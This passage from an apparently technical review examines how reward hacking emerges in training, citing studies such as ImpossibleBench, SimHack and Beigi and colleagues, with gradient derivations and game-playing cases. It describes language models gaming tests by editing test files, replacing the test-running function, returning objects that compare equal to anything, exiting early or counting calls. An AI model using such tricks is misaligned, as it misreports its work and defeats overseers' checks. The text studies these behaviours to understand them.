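A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. For self-praise in the instruction-following task, the ratio was 0.53, so self-praise was more common in poor answers. For example, if 10 percent of poor answers contained self-praise, about 5.6 percent of good answers would.

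The researchers also asked the initial model directly to produce each feature and counted how often it succeeded.

| Feature | Task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Success when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 95% |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 | 95% |
| Output format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 66% |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 | 100% |
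| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 | 99% |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 100% |
| Blessing phrases | Instructions | Not given | None | 99% |
| Output format | Health | Not given | None | 66% |

Features with lower ratios generally became exploits later. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training on the real task also reinforces whatever tends to come with good answers. In the health task, for example, a closing line such as "feel free to ask" could spread partly because helpful answers often end that way. Training on the real task would do little to reinforce self-praise, because it was more common in poor answers.

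Being able to produce a feature was clearly not enough for the model to learn to exploit it quickly, or at all. The initial model praised itself in 95 percent of responses when asked, yet self-praise took longer than any other exploit to set in. It could write blessing phrases almost every time, but it never learned to exploit them in the instruction-following task. The researchers think the two missing exploits were too rare in those tasks for the model to find. This would fit the discovery-time formula, but it is a guess, because they don't report how often the initial model produced each feature without being asked.

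The odds ratio doesn't measure how often a feature appears. A feature that appears in one response in a million could still have a high ratio if it appears mostly in good answers. Frequency and association with good answers probably both matter, but this study measured only the association.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also claim that the link between the odds ratio and onset holds for different sizes of bonus, but their own results contradict this. They repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. In both cases, the output format had a higher odds ratio than the particular words, so it should have become an exploit earlier. It became one later, at step 316 compared with 133 for the words when the bonus was 0.3, and at step 262 compared with 70 when it was 1.0. The explanation therefore rests mainly on six runs with one bonus size, and these runs differ in other ways, such as how hard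 each feature is to produce.

### Tasks with no honest solution

In the extreme case, a task has no honest solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in two collections of programming problems. In some tasks, they changed one expected result, so that a test might require a function to return 5 where the instructions called for 4. In others, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any solution that passed had to be an exploit.

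The relative difficulty of the two behaviors does not alone determine whether a model exploits a task. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, exploited 76 percent of the tasks with one changed result that came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, but only 2.9 percent of similar tasks from LiveCodeBench, which consists of shorter, self-contained problems. If only relative difficulty mattered, a capable model should exploit every one of these tasks.

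The low rate on the shorter problems came from the instructions rather than a lack of skill. When Zhong and colleagues used looser instructions on the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 exploited 92 percent of the tasks. When they told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, the rate fell to 1 percent.

Letting the models flag a task for a human and stop also helped. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's exploit rate from 54 to 9 percent and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49 to 12 percent. The rate for Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, changed much less.

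Other changes made the exploit itself harder or easier to carry out. Exploitation fell to nearly zero when the models couldn't see the tests, because they had no way to know which wrong result would pass. Letting them submit several solutions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average exploitation rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

The models also used different exploits on the same tasks. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as recognizing particular tests or creating objects that compare as equal to anything. Their programs might also count how often the tests had called a function and return a different result each time. The easiest route to the same loophole can therefore differ between models.

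These figures come from finished models that had already been trained in many ways. They measure how often a model uses an exploit when nothing else can pass, but they provide little evidence about how training first produces an exploit. Some of the tasks were also faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, excludes 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one changed result (16 percent) and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests (19 percent). In these tasks, the change had broken the test file, for example by leaving code that couldn't run, so the original rates for SWE-bench are only approximate.

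Newer models seem to exploit impossible tasks less often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model exploited 37.5 percent of a similar set of impossible programming problems without an instruction not to, and 20 percent with one. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 45 and 37.5 percent. Results were less consistent on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. The instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but Opus 4.6 exploited more of these tasks with the instruction (31.6 percent) than without it (24 percent).

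The honest solution was unreachable in all these tests, but the rate of exploitation ranged from about 1 to 92 percent. A model's existing habits and its instructions strongly affect how often it exploits, even when an exploit is the only way to score.

### Exploits that researchers had to introduce

Exploits are not always easy to reach. According to Wong and colleagues, earlier experiments often needed more than an open loophole and a training run to produce them. They write that two previous set-ups, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), relied on prompts, additional training or penalties for long responses to get models to exploit a loophole.

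Such preparation can greatly shorten the time it takes to discover an exploit. Suppose the initial model produces an exploit once in ten million responses. In a training run with 102,400 responses, it would have about a 1 percent chance of producing the exploit at all. If a prompt that describes the loophole raises the rate to one in a hundred, the exploit will probably appear two or three times in the first step, even though the loophole and its reward haven't changed.

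Experiments in which researchers must prepare the model before it finds an exploit count against the idea that exploits are generally easier to reach than intended solutions. They are weaker evidence that a particular exploit was harder to reach than its intended solution, because researchers may also prepare a model to save computing time or to make the exploit appear reliably.

Wong and colleagues designed their three tasks so that exploits would appear without such preparation, and exploits did appear. But two of the prompts still helped the model. The programming prompt named the function that the model had to replace, and the medical prompt contained the answer that would earn partial reward. Without the function's name, the model would have had to guess it, and the exploit might have been too rare to be discovered. The biography prompt contained no clue, but the model was already good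 at inventing details.

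## What happens after both an exploit and a real solution have been found

An exploit that appears before the first real solution has a head start. As training continues, both behaviors soon appear among the rollouts, and each one's share of the responses then becomes important. Whether the exploit keeps its lead depends on how the optimizer updates the policy and on how well learning from one problem generalizes to others.

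### Two behaviors with the same reward

Suppose a language model responds to a programming problem in one of three ways. It exploits the tests with probability *h*, solves the problem with probability *c*, or fails with probability *o*. The policy stores one adjustable number for each behavior, called a *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns the three logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For the exploit,

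$$h = \frac{e^{z_h}}{e^{z_h} + e^{z_c} + e^{z_o}}.$$

The formulas for *h*, *c* and *o* differ only in their numerators. The denominator therefore cancels in *h*/*c*, and $\ln(h/c) = z_h - z_c$. The exploit becomes more likely relative to correct answers whenever its logit rises faster than theirs.

Let exploits and correct answers both earn 1 and failures earn 0, so the average reward is $h + c$. A small increase in $z_h$ raises *h* at the rate $h(1-h)$ and lowers *c* at the rate $hc$, because some of the extra exploits replace correct answers. An optimizer that follows the gradient changes each logit in proportion to its net effect on the average reward:

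$$\frac{dz_h}{dt} = h(1-h) - hc = h(1-h-c).$$

The same steps give $c(1-h-c)$ for correct answers. Subtracting one from the other shows how the competition develops:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{h}{c} = (h-c)(1-h-c).$$

The right side is positive if exploits are more common than correct answers and negative if they are less common, so the more common behavior becomes even more common relative to the other. The factor $1-h-c$ is the share of responses that fail, so the ratio stops changing once every response earns the reward.

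The more common of the two behaviors gains because the policy produces it more often, so training reinforces it more often. According to *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), a single sampled response moves the logits most when the policy had concentrated on other responses. A rare exploit therefore gets a large update when it appears, but the smaller, more frequent updates to the common behavior add up to more.

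Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove a general version of this result. When any number of fixed behaviors tie for the highest average reward, a more common one always gains relative to a rarer one. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the effect with GRPO, the training method introduced in the previous section, on a small task with three correct answers. The most common answer steadily gained relative to the others, faster and more predictably when it started further ahead. A rarer answer couldn't recover once the policy had stopped sampling it.

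Suppose the model in the example starts out exploiting the tests in 1 percent of its responses and solving the problem in 20 percent. Solving the equations shows that by the time 90 percent of responses earn the reward, 89.2 percent are correct answers and 0.8 percent are exploits. Correct answers then outnumber exploits by about 111 to 1, up from 20 to 1 at the start.

This growth depends on the update rule. The *natural policy gradient* measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its logits. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that each logit then changes by the difference between its behavior's reward and the average reward. The logits for exploits and correct answers both change by $1-h-c$, so the ratio between their probabilities stays fixed. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes the same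 rule as multiplying each probability by a factor that depends only on the expected reward. This resembles the idealized evolution in the first section, where two behaviors with equal scores kept their initial ratio.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same competition described above. Their claim that the policy must collapse onto a few outcomes under any optimization algorithm is too strong, because the natural gradient is a counterexample when the rewards are equal. Their evidence for ordinary methods is good. On a grid with four equally rewarding regions, GRPO concentrated most of its attempts on one of them.

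To prevent this collapse, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the frequency of its outcome, so that equally good outcomes end up equally common. This would help preserve several correct answers, but also a rare exploit. If the grader gave exploits and correct answers the same reward, and the method counted them as two outcomes, the exploit would grow from 1 percent to about half of all responses.

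### Why a rare exploit can still take over

The calculation above covers only one problem. Each problem in the training set needs its own solution, but a single exploit may work on all of them.

Take 100 problems. On each one, exploits start at 1 percent and correct answers at 20 percent, and both earn 1. All problems share one exploit logit, but each has its own logits for solving and failing. The average reward over all problems gives each problem a weight of 1/100. The exploit's logit collects a contribution from all 100, while a solution's logit collects one from a single problem:

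$$\frac{dz_h}{dt} = h(1-h-c) = 0.0079, \qquad \frac{dz_c}{dt} = \frac{c(1-h-c)}{100} = 0.00158.$$

Training initially reinforces the exploit five times as fast as any single solution, even though the exploit is 20 times rarer. For *N* problems, the ratio of these reinforcement rates is $Nh/c$, so the exploit would be reinforced faster whenever there are more than 20 problems.

If we follow the equations further, the share of correct answers rises from 20 to about 25 percent, then falls as the exploit spreads. The table compares the outcomes when 90 percent of responses earn the reward.

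| | Exploits | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 20% |
| One problem, ordinary gradient | 0.8% | 89.2% |
| One problem, natural gradient | 4.3% | 85.7% |
| 100 problems with a shared exploit, ordinary gradient | 85.8% | 4.2% |

For simplicity, the illustration uses the exact gradient, so chance plays no part, and gives every problem the same starting shares. It also follows the ordinary gradient. The natural gradient would cancel the exploit's advantage and keep the ratio at 1 to 20. Common training methods such as AdamW, which rescale each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, could also reduce the advantage.

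The least realistic assumption is that solving one problem teaches the model nothing about the others. If each solution helped as much on four other problems as on its own, the exploit and the solutions would start out equal, and with more overlap the solutions would be ahead. Real programming problems surely require some of the same skills. But a model that has learned to replace the test program can do it again with almost no adjustment, whereas a model that has become better at programming in general still has to work out each new problem.

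Models don't always carry exploits over from one problem to the next so easily. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to exploit these problems very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits, and EleutherAI suspects that they rarely carry an exploit over to another problem. GPT-OSS models carried exploits over much more readily after training on examples. Wong and colleagues also used a Qwen 3 model, which did learn to exploit their programming task, but there the same trick worked on every problem. With 26 types of exploit, each trick may have worked on too few problems to build up a comparable advantage.

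A rare exploit has another way to win. The equations treat correct answers as a behavior that training can reinforce separately from failures, but a model can't produce a correct answer at will. It can only attempt the problem, and some attempts fail. Suppose it exploits the tests with probability *h* and attempts the problem with probability $a = 1 - h$, and an attempt succeeds with probability *q*. The ordinary gradient then gives

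$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{h}{a} = 2ha(1-q).$$

This is never negative, so the exploit gains however rare it is, although slowly at first. It stops gaining only if the success rate reaches 100 percent. The exploit also gains under the natural gradient, at the rate $1-q$. A head start for honest attempts therefore protects them only if the model becomes nearly perfect before the exploit spreads.

Real training probably mixes the two pictures, since reinforcing correct answers also makes later attempts better. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report a run in which the head start wasn't enough in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming contest problems with an incomplete set of tests, and rewarded it for the fraction its program passed. The test program had three loopholes. A response could return an object that compares as equal to anything,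 exit early, or add a file that changes how the tests run.

Real solutions dominated early in training. The pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100, then fell to 12 percent. Exploits reached a sustained 25 percent of responses only around step 164 and eventually made up about 65 percent. An exploit could earn the full reward every time, while attempts at a real solution still failed often, as in the equation for attempts.

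*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a related pattern in four models. Exploitation began when the true success rate stopped improving in two of them, and when it dropped in the other two. A plateau could let an exploit spread because the model is no longer getting better at the task. A drop is harder to interpret, because a spreading exploit itself lowers the success rate by replacing real attempts at the task.

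### When exploits become dominant

*SimHack* reports the largest set of training runs on this question, with 325 runs and more than 19 million rollouts on LeetCode programming problems. The runs trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. In 305 of them, a response could replace the function that runs the tests, the same loophole Wong and colleagues used. In the other 20, the prompt asked for minimal code, and a program only had to pass the examples printed in the problem to earn full reward.

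*SimHack* defines *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole. An exploit may have been present for hundreds of steps by then, so onset marks when it becomes common rather than when it is discovered. If a run never reaches one half, *SimHack* treats its last step as the onset.

Some models that often exploited the tests before training were much slower to reach onset than others that rarely did. Even from the same starting model, the time to onset varied with the order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

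In the 20 runs with printed examples, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common at first among the responses that passed only the examples. Programs that simply listed the expected outputs were much rarer, but they eventually took over. This fits the shared-exploit illustration, because listing the printed outputs works on any problem, while a wrong algorithm that happens to pass the examples is specific to one. Listing the outputs may also pass the examples more reliably, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

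The simulator in *SimHack* includes such effects between problems. It tracks the probabilities of correct, exploiting and other responses for every problem, and estimates how reinforcing a response to one problem changes the responses to the rest. *SimHack* fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to forecast the median onset of the larger one under eight training recipes. The forecasts were off by 11 percent on average, compared with 24 percent for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. *SimHack* didn't test a version of the simulator without these effects, so the accuracy doesn't prove that they were necessary.

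Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments that seem at first to contradict the finding about starting rates. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B to write a story about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using one particular word.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
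| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

In Prime Intellect's experiment, initial frequency predicted the order of onset perfectly. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent by step 100 and was still rising, so its rarity had slowed the exploit without preventing it. But the experiment changed only the rewarded word and kept the model and task the same. The models in *SimHack* can also differ in how well they solve the problems, which affects how strongly correct answers compete with the exploit. A higher starting rate probably makes an exploit take off sooner if nothing else changes, but it isn't enough to predict onset across models and training recipes.

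Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 could make exploitation start earlier, because GRPO can reinforce an exploit only when it appears in a problem's group of rollouts. If one response in a thousand is an exploit, a group of 16 has a 1.6 percent chance of containing one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2 percent chance. *SimHack* gives the same explanation, that larger groups make a rare exploit easier to discover.

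This result doesn't establish that the exploit took over after fewer responses. With 16 problems per step, 64 rollouts per problem produce 1,024 responses per step instead of the usual 256. The exploit could therefore take over in half as many steps but after twice as many responses.

*SimHack* also tested a common training order, in which a model starts with the problems it solves most often and moves on to harder ones. Exploitation began earlier with this order than with many of the alternatives, whereas Wong and colleagues had found that training on easier problems made exploitation rarer and delayed it.

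The two results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Wong and colleagues added easier problems to the training set, so correct answers could compete with the exploit throughout training. The easy-first runs used the same problems as the runs with other orders but left the hardest until late. Few responses are correct at that stage, so the exploit faces less competition. *SimHack* suggests this weaker competition as a possible explanation but doesn't test it separately.

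Prime Intellect's experiments with task difficulty add some support. The experiments varied how hard it was to follow a list of writing instructions while secretly rewarding the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every instruction at once, which it almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half of all responses after 38 steps. When the task was moderately hard and the model could gradually improve, this took 58 or 77 steps. These appear to be single runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

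The word also spread fairly quickly, in 47 and 51 steps, when the model could already do the task perfectly. That part of the result probably doesn't apply to the programming experiments, where an exploit adds no reward to a correct solution. The hidden word earned a bonus on top of the task reward, so it increased the reward even for a perfect answer.

Difficulty has a similar effect on models that have finished training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with exploits available in each game. Most of the models used exploits more often in the harder versions. The models were not being trained during these games, so the result doesn't show how an exploit becomes more common during training.

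The order of the problems can also delay exploits. *SimHack* used a simulator to choose four new orders, then tested them in real training runs. On average, exploits took 97 percent longer to become dominant than they did with four standard orders. The problems, the loophole and the rewards were the same, so a higher maximum payoff for the exploit can't explain why it took over sooner under the standard orders.

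### What happened when researchers closed the loophole

Closing a loophole lets researchers see what an optimizer does when the exploit no longer competes with the intended solution. After Karl Sims fixed the errors in the simulated physics that his creatures had exploited to swim and jump, they evolved many other ways of moving.

Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case from the development of NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train robots that evolve while the game is running. Players place walls in the robots' way so that they learn to go around obstacles. Instead, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them climb up and over the walls because of a little-known bug in the game's physics software. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

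This outcome shows that the same optimizer could learn to walk around the walls, but it doesn't show that walking around was harder to learn than climbing. Suppose the robots needed ten generations to discover each behavior, and climbing over a wall got them to the other side sooner. Evolution would have favored climbing because it scored higher, and the robots would have switched to walking around once climbing stopped working. The outcome would look the same if climbing had taken two generations to discover and walking around had taken a hundred.

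The number of generations each behavior took to evolve would distinguish these explanations, but Lehman and colleagues don't report it. It would also matter whether the developers restarted evolution after the fix. Robots that had already evolved to move toward a goal and steer would have had much less left to learn than a new population.

Some fixes led to new exploits. Charles Ofria studied self-copying computer programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested every mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

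Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs began to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that performed these tasks half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates across generations. The programs could reach several exploits, but there was no intended skill to compare them with, because Ofria wanted the copying rate to stay the same.

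Researchers can run a more controlled version of the experiment with language models, because they can copy a partly trained model and continue training the copies under different rewards. Beigi and colleagues did this at about step 180, when 40 percent of responses were exploits. In three of the copies, they closed two of the three loopholes, and the exploitation mostly moved to the one they left open. Sixty steps later, the remaining exploit accounted for 85 to 91 percent of all exploits and 49 to 61 percent of all responses, depending on which loophole was open.

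Another copy of the model was trained with the complete set of tests in place of the flawed reward. Exploits fell from 40 to 6 percent of responses within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, while real solutions recovered toward 49 percent. The model can't have learned to program from scratch in so few steps, so it must have kept most of that skill while exploits were dominant.

An experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows that training can completely hide a skill without erasing it. They trained a small language model to answer questions as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the opposite. The questions differed only in their labels. When they then rewarded correct answers to A questions only, nearly every response came from Alice, and accuracy on B questions fell from 40 percent to zero. The model could still answer the questions,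 but the label B now led it to refuse.

The exploit also survived, making up about 3 percent of responses after 80 steps with the complete tests. When Beigi and colleagues then restored the flawed reward, exploits returned to a sustained 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time, because training didn't have to discover them again. If exploits spread at a similar speed both times, most of the original 164 steps were spent reaching 3 percent, and only the last 20 or so going from 3 to 25 percent.

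## Exploits that needed more skill or came later than the intended solution

In Beigi and colleagues' training run, real solutions to programming problems dominated early on and exploits spread later. Several other exploits appeared only after the optimizer had learned part of the intended skill, and some could not have appeared any sooner, because the skill was part of the exploit. If an exploit *E* requires the intended skill *I*, the probability that an attempt produces the exploit is

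$$P(E) = P(I)\,P(E \mid I) \le P(I).$$

Every attempt that produces an exploit of this kind also produces the skill, so the exploit can't take fewer attempts to find, on average, than the skill. These exploits are therefore not easier to reach.

### Two exploits in Q\*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, avoids enemies and finishes a level by changing the color of every platform. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) evolved neural networks to play it. The method starts from a random network with about 1.7 million weights. In each generation, it makes 798 slightly altered copies, plays one game with each, and moves the original network toward a weighted average of the 50 best.

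One evolved agent collected some points, then stopped progressing through the level. It let an enemy come close and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life with each jump but earned enough points to gain another. Lehman and colleagues write instead that a known bug kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. On either account, the agent could repeat the cycle until the game reached its time limit.

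Baiting the enemy fits the claim that exploits are often easier to reach, because one well-timed jump replaced visits to all the remaining platforms. But baiting also kept earning points for as long as the game lasted, so its higher reward would explain the exploit just as well.

Another agent found a bug in Q\*bert that doesn't fit the claim well. It finished the first level by visiting the platforms in a particular order. The game then didn't advance to the second level, the platforms started to blink, and the agent quickly gained points while hopping around, apparently at random. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the best published score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug after decades of play.

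The scores give some idea of how often the blinking-platform bug appeared. In their main comparison, Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on Q\*bert. The networks averaged 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850 points after the equivalent of one hour on 800 processors, and 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 after five hours. The highest average almost certainly belongs to the agent that found the bug. That agent triggered it in eight of its 30 test games, and eight scores of nearly a million points each would produce about that average.

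One run in three found the bug, and none found it in the first hour. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't say how many runs baited the enemy or when they began to, so we can't tell whether the easier exploit was also more common.

The size of the reward probably mattered little to this optimizer, because it weights the 50 best copies by rank rather than by score. Its formula gives the top copy about 8 percent of the total weight, whether it wins by ten points or by 900,000. A copy that used the bug only had to outscore the other copies.

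Someone who accepts the claim could object that finishing one level is the wrong comparison. To earn nearly a million points without the bug, an agent would have had to score about forty times the previous record. The bug was harder to reach than the end of the first level, but almost certainly easier to reach than that score would have been without it. The case therefore counts against the claim only if the intended solution is ordinary competent play.

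In other games, the easiest behavior to reach was often neither an exploit nor good play. Most runs on Seaquest, a submarine game, produced an agent that dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and soon died because it didn't react to its falling oxygen supply.

### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents were trained to play hide-and-seek. The arena contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps, and agents could grab objects or lock them in place. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 point if the seekers saw none of them and lost 1 point otherwise, while the seekers earned the opposite. The first 40 percent of each game was a preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move and neither team was rewarded.

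Both teams kept adapting to each other, and new strategies appeared in the same order in three training runs.

| Strategy | Team | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Few |
| Building a fort from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using a ramp to jump into the fort | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the fort | Hiders | About 110 million |
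| Surfing to the fort on a box | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking every box before building the fort | Hiders | Later, number not given |

Surfing relied on a flaw in the game's physics, which let agents push themselves in any direction even when they weren't standing on the ground. If a seeker stood on a box and held on to it, the box moved along with the seeker. To surf, a seeker had to drag a box to the edge of the arena, where the hiders had locked the ramps, climb a ramp onto the box, ride it to the fort, and jump in. Surfing therefore included ramp climbing, which the seekers had learned roughly 280 million games earlier.

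It is fairer to measure the search for surfing from when the hiders learned to lock the ramps, because surfing was of little use while the seekers could simply move a ramp to the fort. From then on, the seekers needed about 270 million games to discover surfing, compared with 75 million to learn to use ramps after the first forts appeared. Baker and colleagues also give a later starting point for ramp locking, 132 million games instead of 110 million, but even with that figure, surfing took more than three times as long to discover as ramp use.

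Surfing spread because the hiders had blocked the easier route into the fort, which was climbing a ramp. The reward was no higher for surfing, since a seeker inside the fort earned the same amount per time step whether it had arrived by ramp or by box.

An earlier exploit fits the claim much better. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) report in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly if nothing penalized them for leaving the play area. The hiders only had to keep doing what they did at the start of training. Baker and colleagues prevented this by subtracting 10 points when an agent went too far outside that area.

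That penalty was already in place in the runs that produced the table. Researchers tend to find the easiest exploits while building an experiment and remove them before the main runs. So published training histories probably show exploits arising later and requiring more skill than they would in an unrepaired environment.

Baker and colleagues also saw an easier strategy displace a harder one. When they removed the walls and left one player on each team, the hiders learned to run away and carry boxes as shields, and the later strategies never appeared.

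In another game, the seekers collected food and the hiders had to protect it. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. After about 70 billion samples of training, the hiders instead learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with long boxes. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance and then quickly fetched a box without blocking their way out.

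The hiders never built the large fort. Trapping the seekers took a lot of coordination, but using only seven boxes to enclose 50 pieces of food spread across much of the arena would presumably have taken more. A behavior that looks difficult can still be easier to reach than the one the designer intended. Whether trapping the seekers was an exploit is also debatable, since the hiders did protect the food.

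### Closing the easier routes

Charles Ofria's self-copying programs also evolved a more complicated exploit after he blocked a simpler route. Once his test deleted mutants that copied themselves faster, the programs evolved to play dead during the test. Lehman and colleagues report that copying rates stayed constant at first and began to rise only later.

The delay makes sense because a program needed two changes after Ofria introduced the test. Before, a single mutation that sped up copying was enough. Afterwards, a program also had to stop copying in the test. A mutant with only the faster copying failed, but one that only stopped copying in the test passed and still copied at its usual speed elsewhere, so its descendants could acquire faster copying later.

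This is the case from the discussion of joint mutations where the first of two mutations is harmless. In that example, both mutations took about 1,000 lifetimes to appear, whereas a single mutation would take about 10. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the individual mutations, so the two-step path is an inference, but it would explain why the programs eventually evolved an exploit they hadn't needed before.

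In one anecdote, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a point in midair. After they modified the simulator, a bug disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm couldn't turn directly toward distant targets. The evolved networks instead turned the elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, which swung the whole robot around, and repeated this until the arm reached the point. Evolution took five times as long as it had before the change.

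The arm did what the researchers wanted, so this wasn't an exploit, but it shows that an optimizer may find a strange, roundabout behavior because nothing easier works. An observer who saw only the whipping arm might conclude that whipping was easier to evolve than turning, although whipping took five times as long to evolve.

### Stronger agents and sudden shifts

Pan and colleagues found that stronger agents were more likely than weaker ones to rely on exploits in several simulated tasks. If exploits were easier than intended solutions, we would expect the opposite. They used four environments: highway traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. In each, they defined a *true reward* that expressed what they wanted, and trained agents on flawed substitutes, which they called *proxy rewards*. They tested nine proxies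 in total.

Their main experiments varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied the number of training steps, how precisely an agent could set its actions, and how accurate its observations were.

The clearest exploit came from a traffic control task in which the researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars they controlled onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then moved faster, so average speed rose, but the stopped cars never got anywhere and the average commute became much longer.

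For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as network size increased. In four of these cases, it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the agents switched to a different behavior. Pan and colleagues call these shifts *phase transitions*.

| Environment | What the proxy rewarded | What larger networks did | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed instead of short commutes | Kept cars from merging | Sudden drop |
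| COVID | Health and the economy, without political cost | Imposed restrictions earlier | Sudden drop |
| Insulin | Low health risk instead of low cost | Gave more insulin | Drop without a sudden shift |
| Riverraid | Staying alive with little shooting, instead of points | Flew better and survived longer | No drop |

Some of these behaviors aren't exploits in the ordinary sense. The larger COVID networks kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which is what they were rewarded for. The larger insulin networks lowered the patient's health risk, although at a higher cost. In both cases, the agents competently pursued goals from which the researchers had deliberately left something out. The stopped cars are better evidence, because leaving people stranded on a ramp isn't a competent way to manage traffic.

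Stopping a car is also a very simple action, so it seems odd that only larger networks learned to do it. The reason may be that a network that gradually slowed its car down would lose reward before it gained any. Suppose 20 cars average 18 meters per second when one of them merges properly. If that car stops instead, the other 19 can drive at 20, and the average is 19. But if it merges at 9 meters per second and holds the others up at 14, the average drops to about 13.8. Pan and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it doesn't show why larger networks got past this drop in reward.

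Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, which fits the view that strong agents adopt exploits because exploits raise that reward. Two other experiments fit this view less well, because higher proxy reward can't explain their declines in true reward. When traffic agents could control acceleration more precisely, true reward fell while proxy reward stayed about the same. More accurate COVID testing had a similar but smaller effect.

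Most of the study compares agents after training, so it shows which behavior they ended with rather than which they found first. An experiment on Riverraid does give some evidence about timing. The true reward was for surviving while flying smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Both rewards rose together at first, but further training on the proxy then reduced the true reward. With the same proxy, this drop did not appear when the researchers varied network size instead of the amount of training, so the result depends on how they measured an agent's strength.

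Some agents in Riverraid also used a simpler loophole, a bug that held their plane at the start of the level while the simulation continued. This earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting. Pan and colleagues don't link this bug to larger networks.

### How a harder exploit comes within reach

The discovery-time formula can produce a sudden shift even if an optimizer's skill improves smoothly. Suppose the intended solution needs three right choices, an exploit needs ten, and the exploit scores higher. As before, each choice is right with probability *p*, and the optimizer has 10,000 attempts. The chance that it finds a behavior with *k* choices at least once is

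$$1 - (1 - p^k)^{10{,}000}.$$

| Chance of getting one choice right | Finds the intended solution | Finds the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost certain | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | Almost certain | 6% |
| 0.4 | Almost certain | 65% |
| 0.5 | Almost certain | Over 99.9% |

An optimizer with a *p* of 0.2 or 0.3 will usually learn the intended solution and appear safe, because the exploit is harder to find. At 0.5, it will almost always find both behaviors, and the exploit can then spread because it scores higher.

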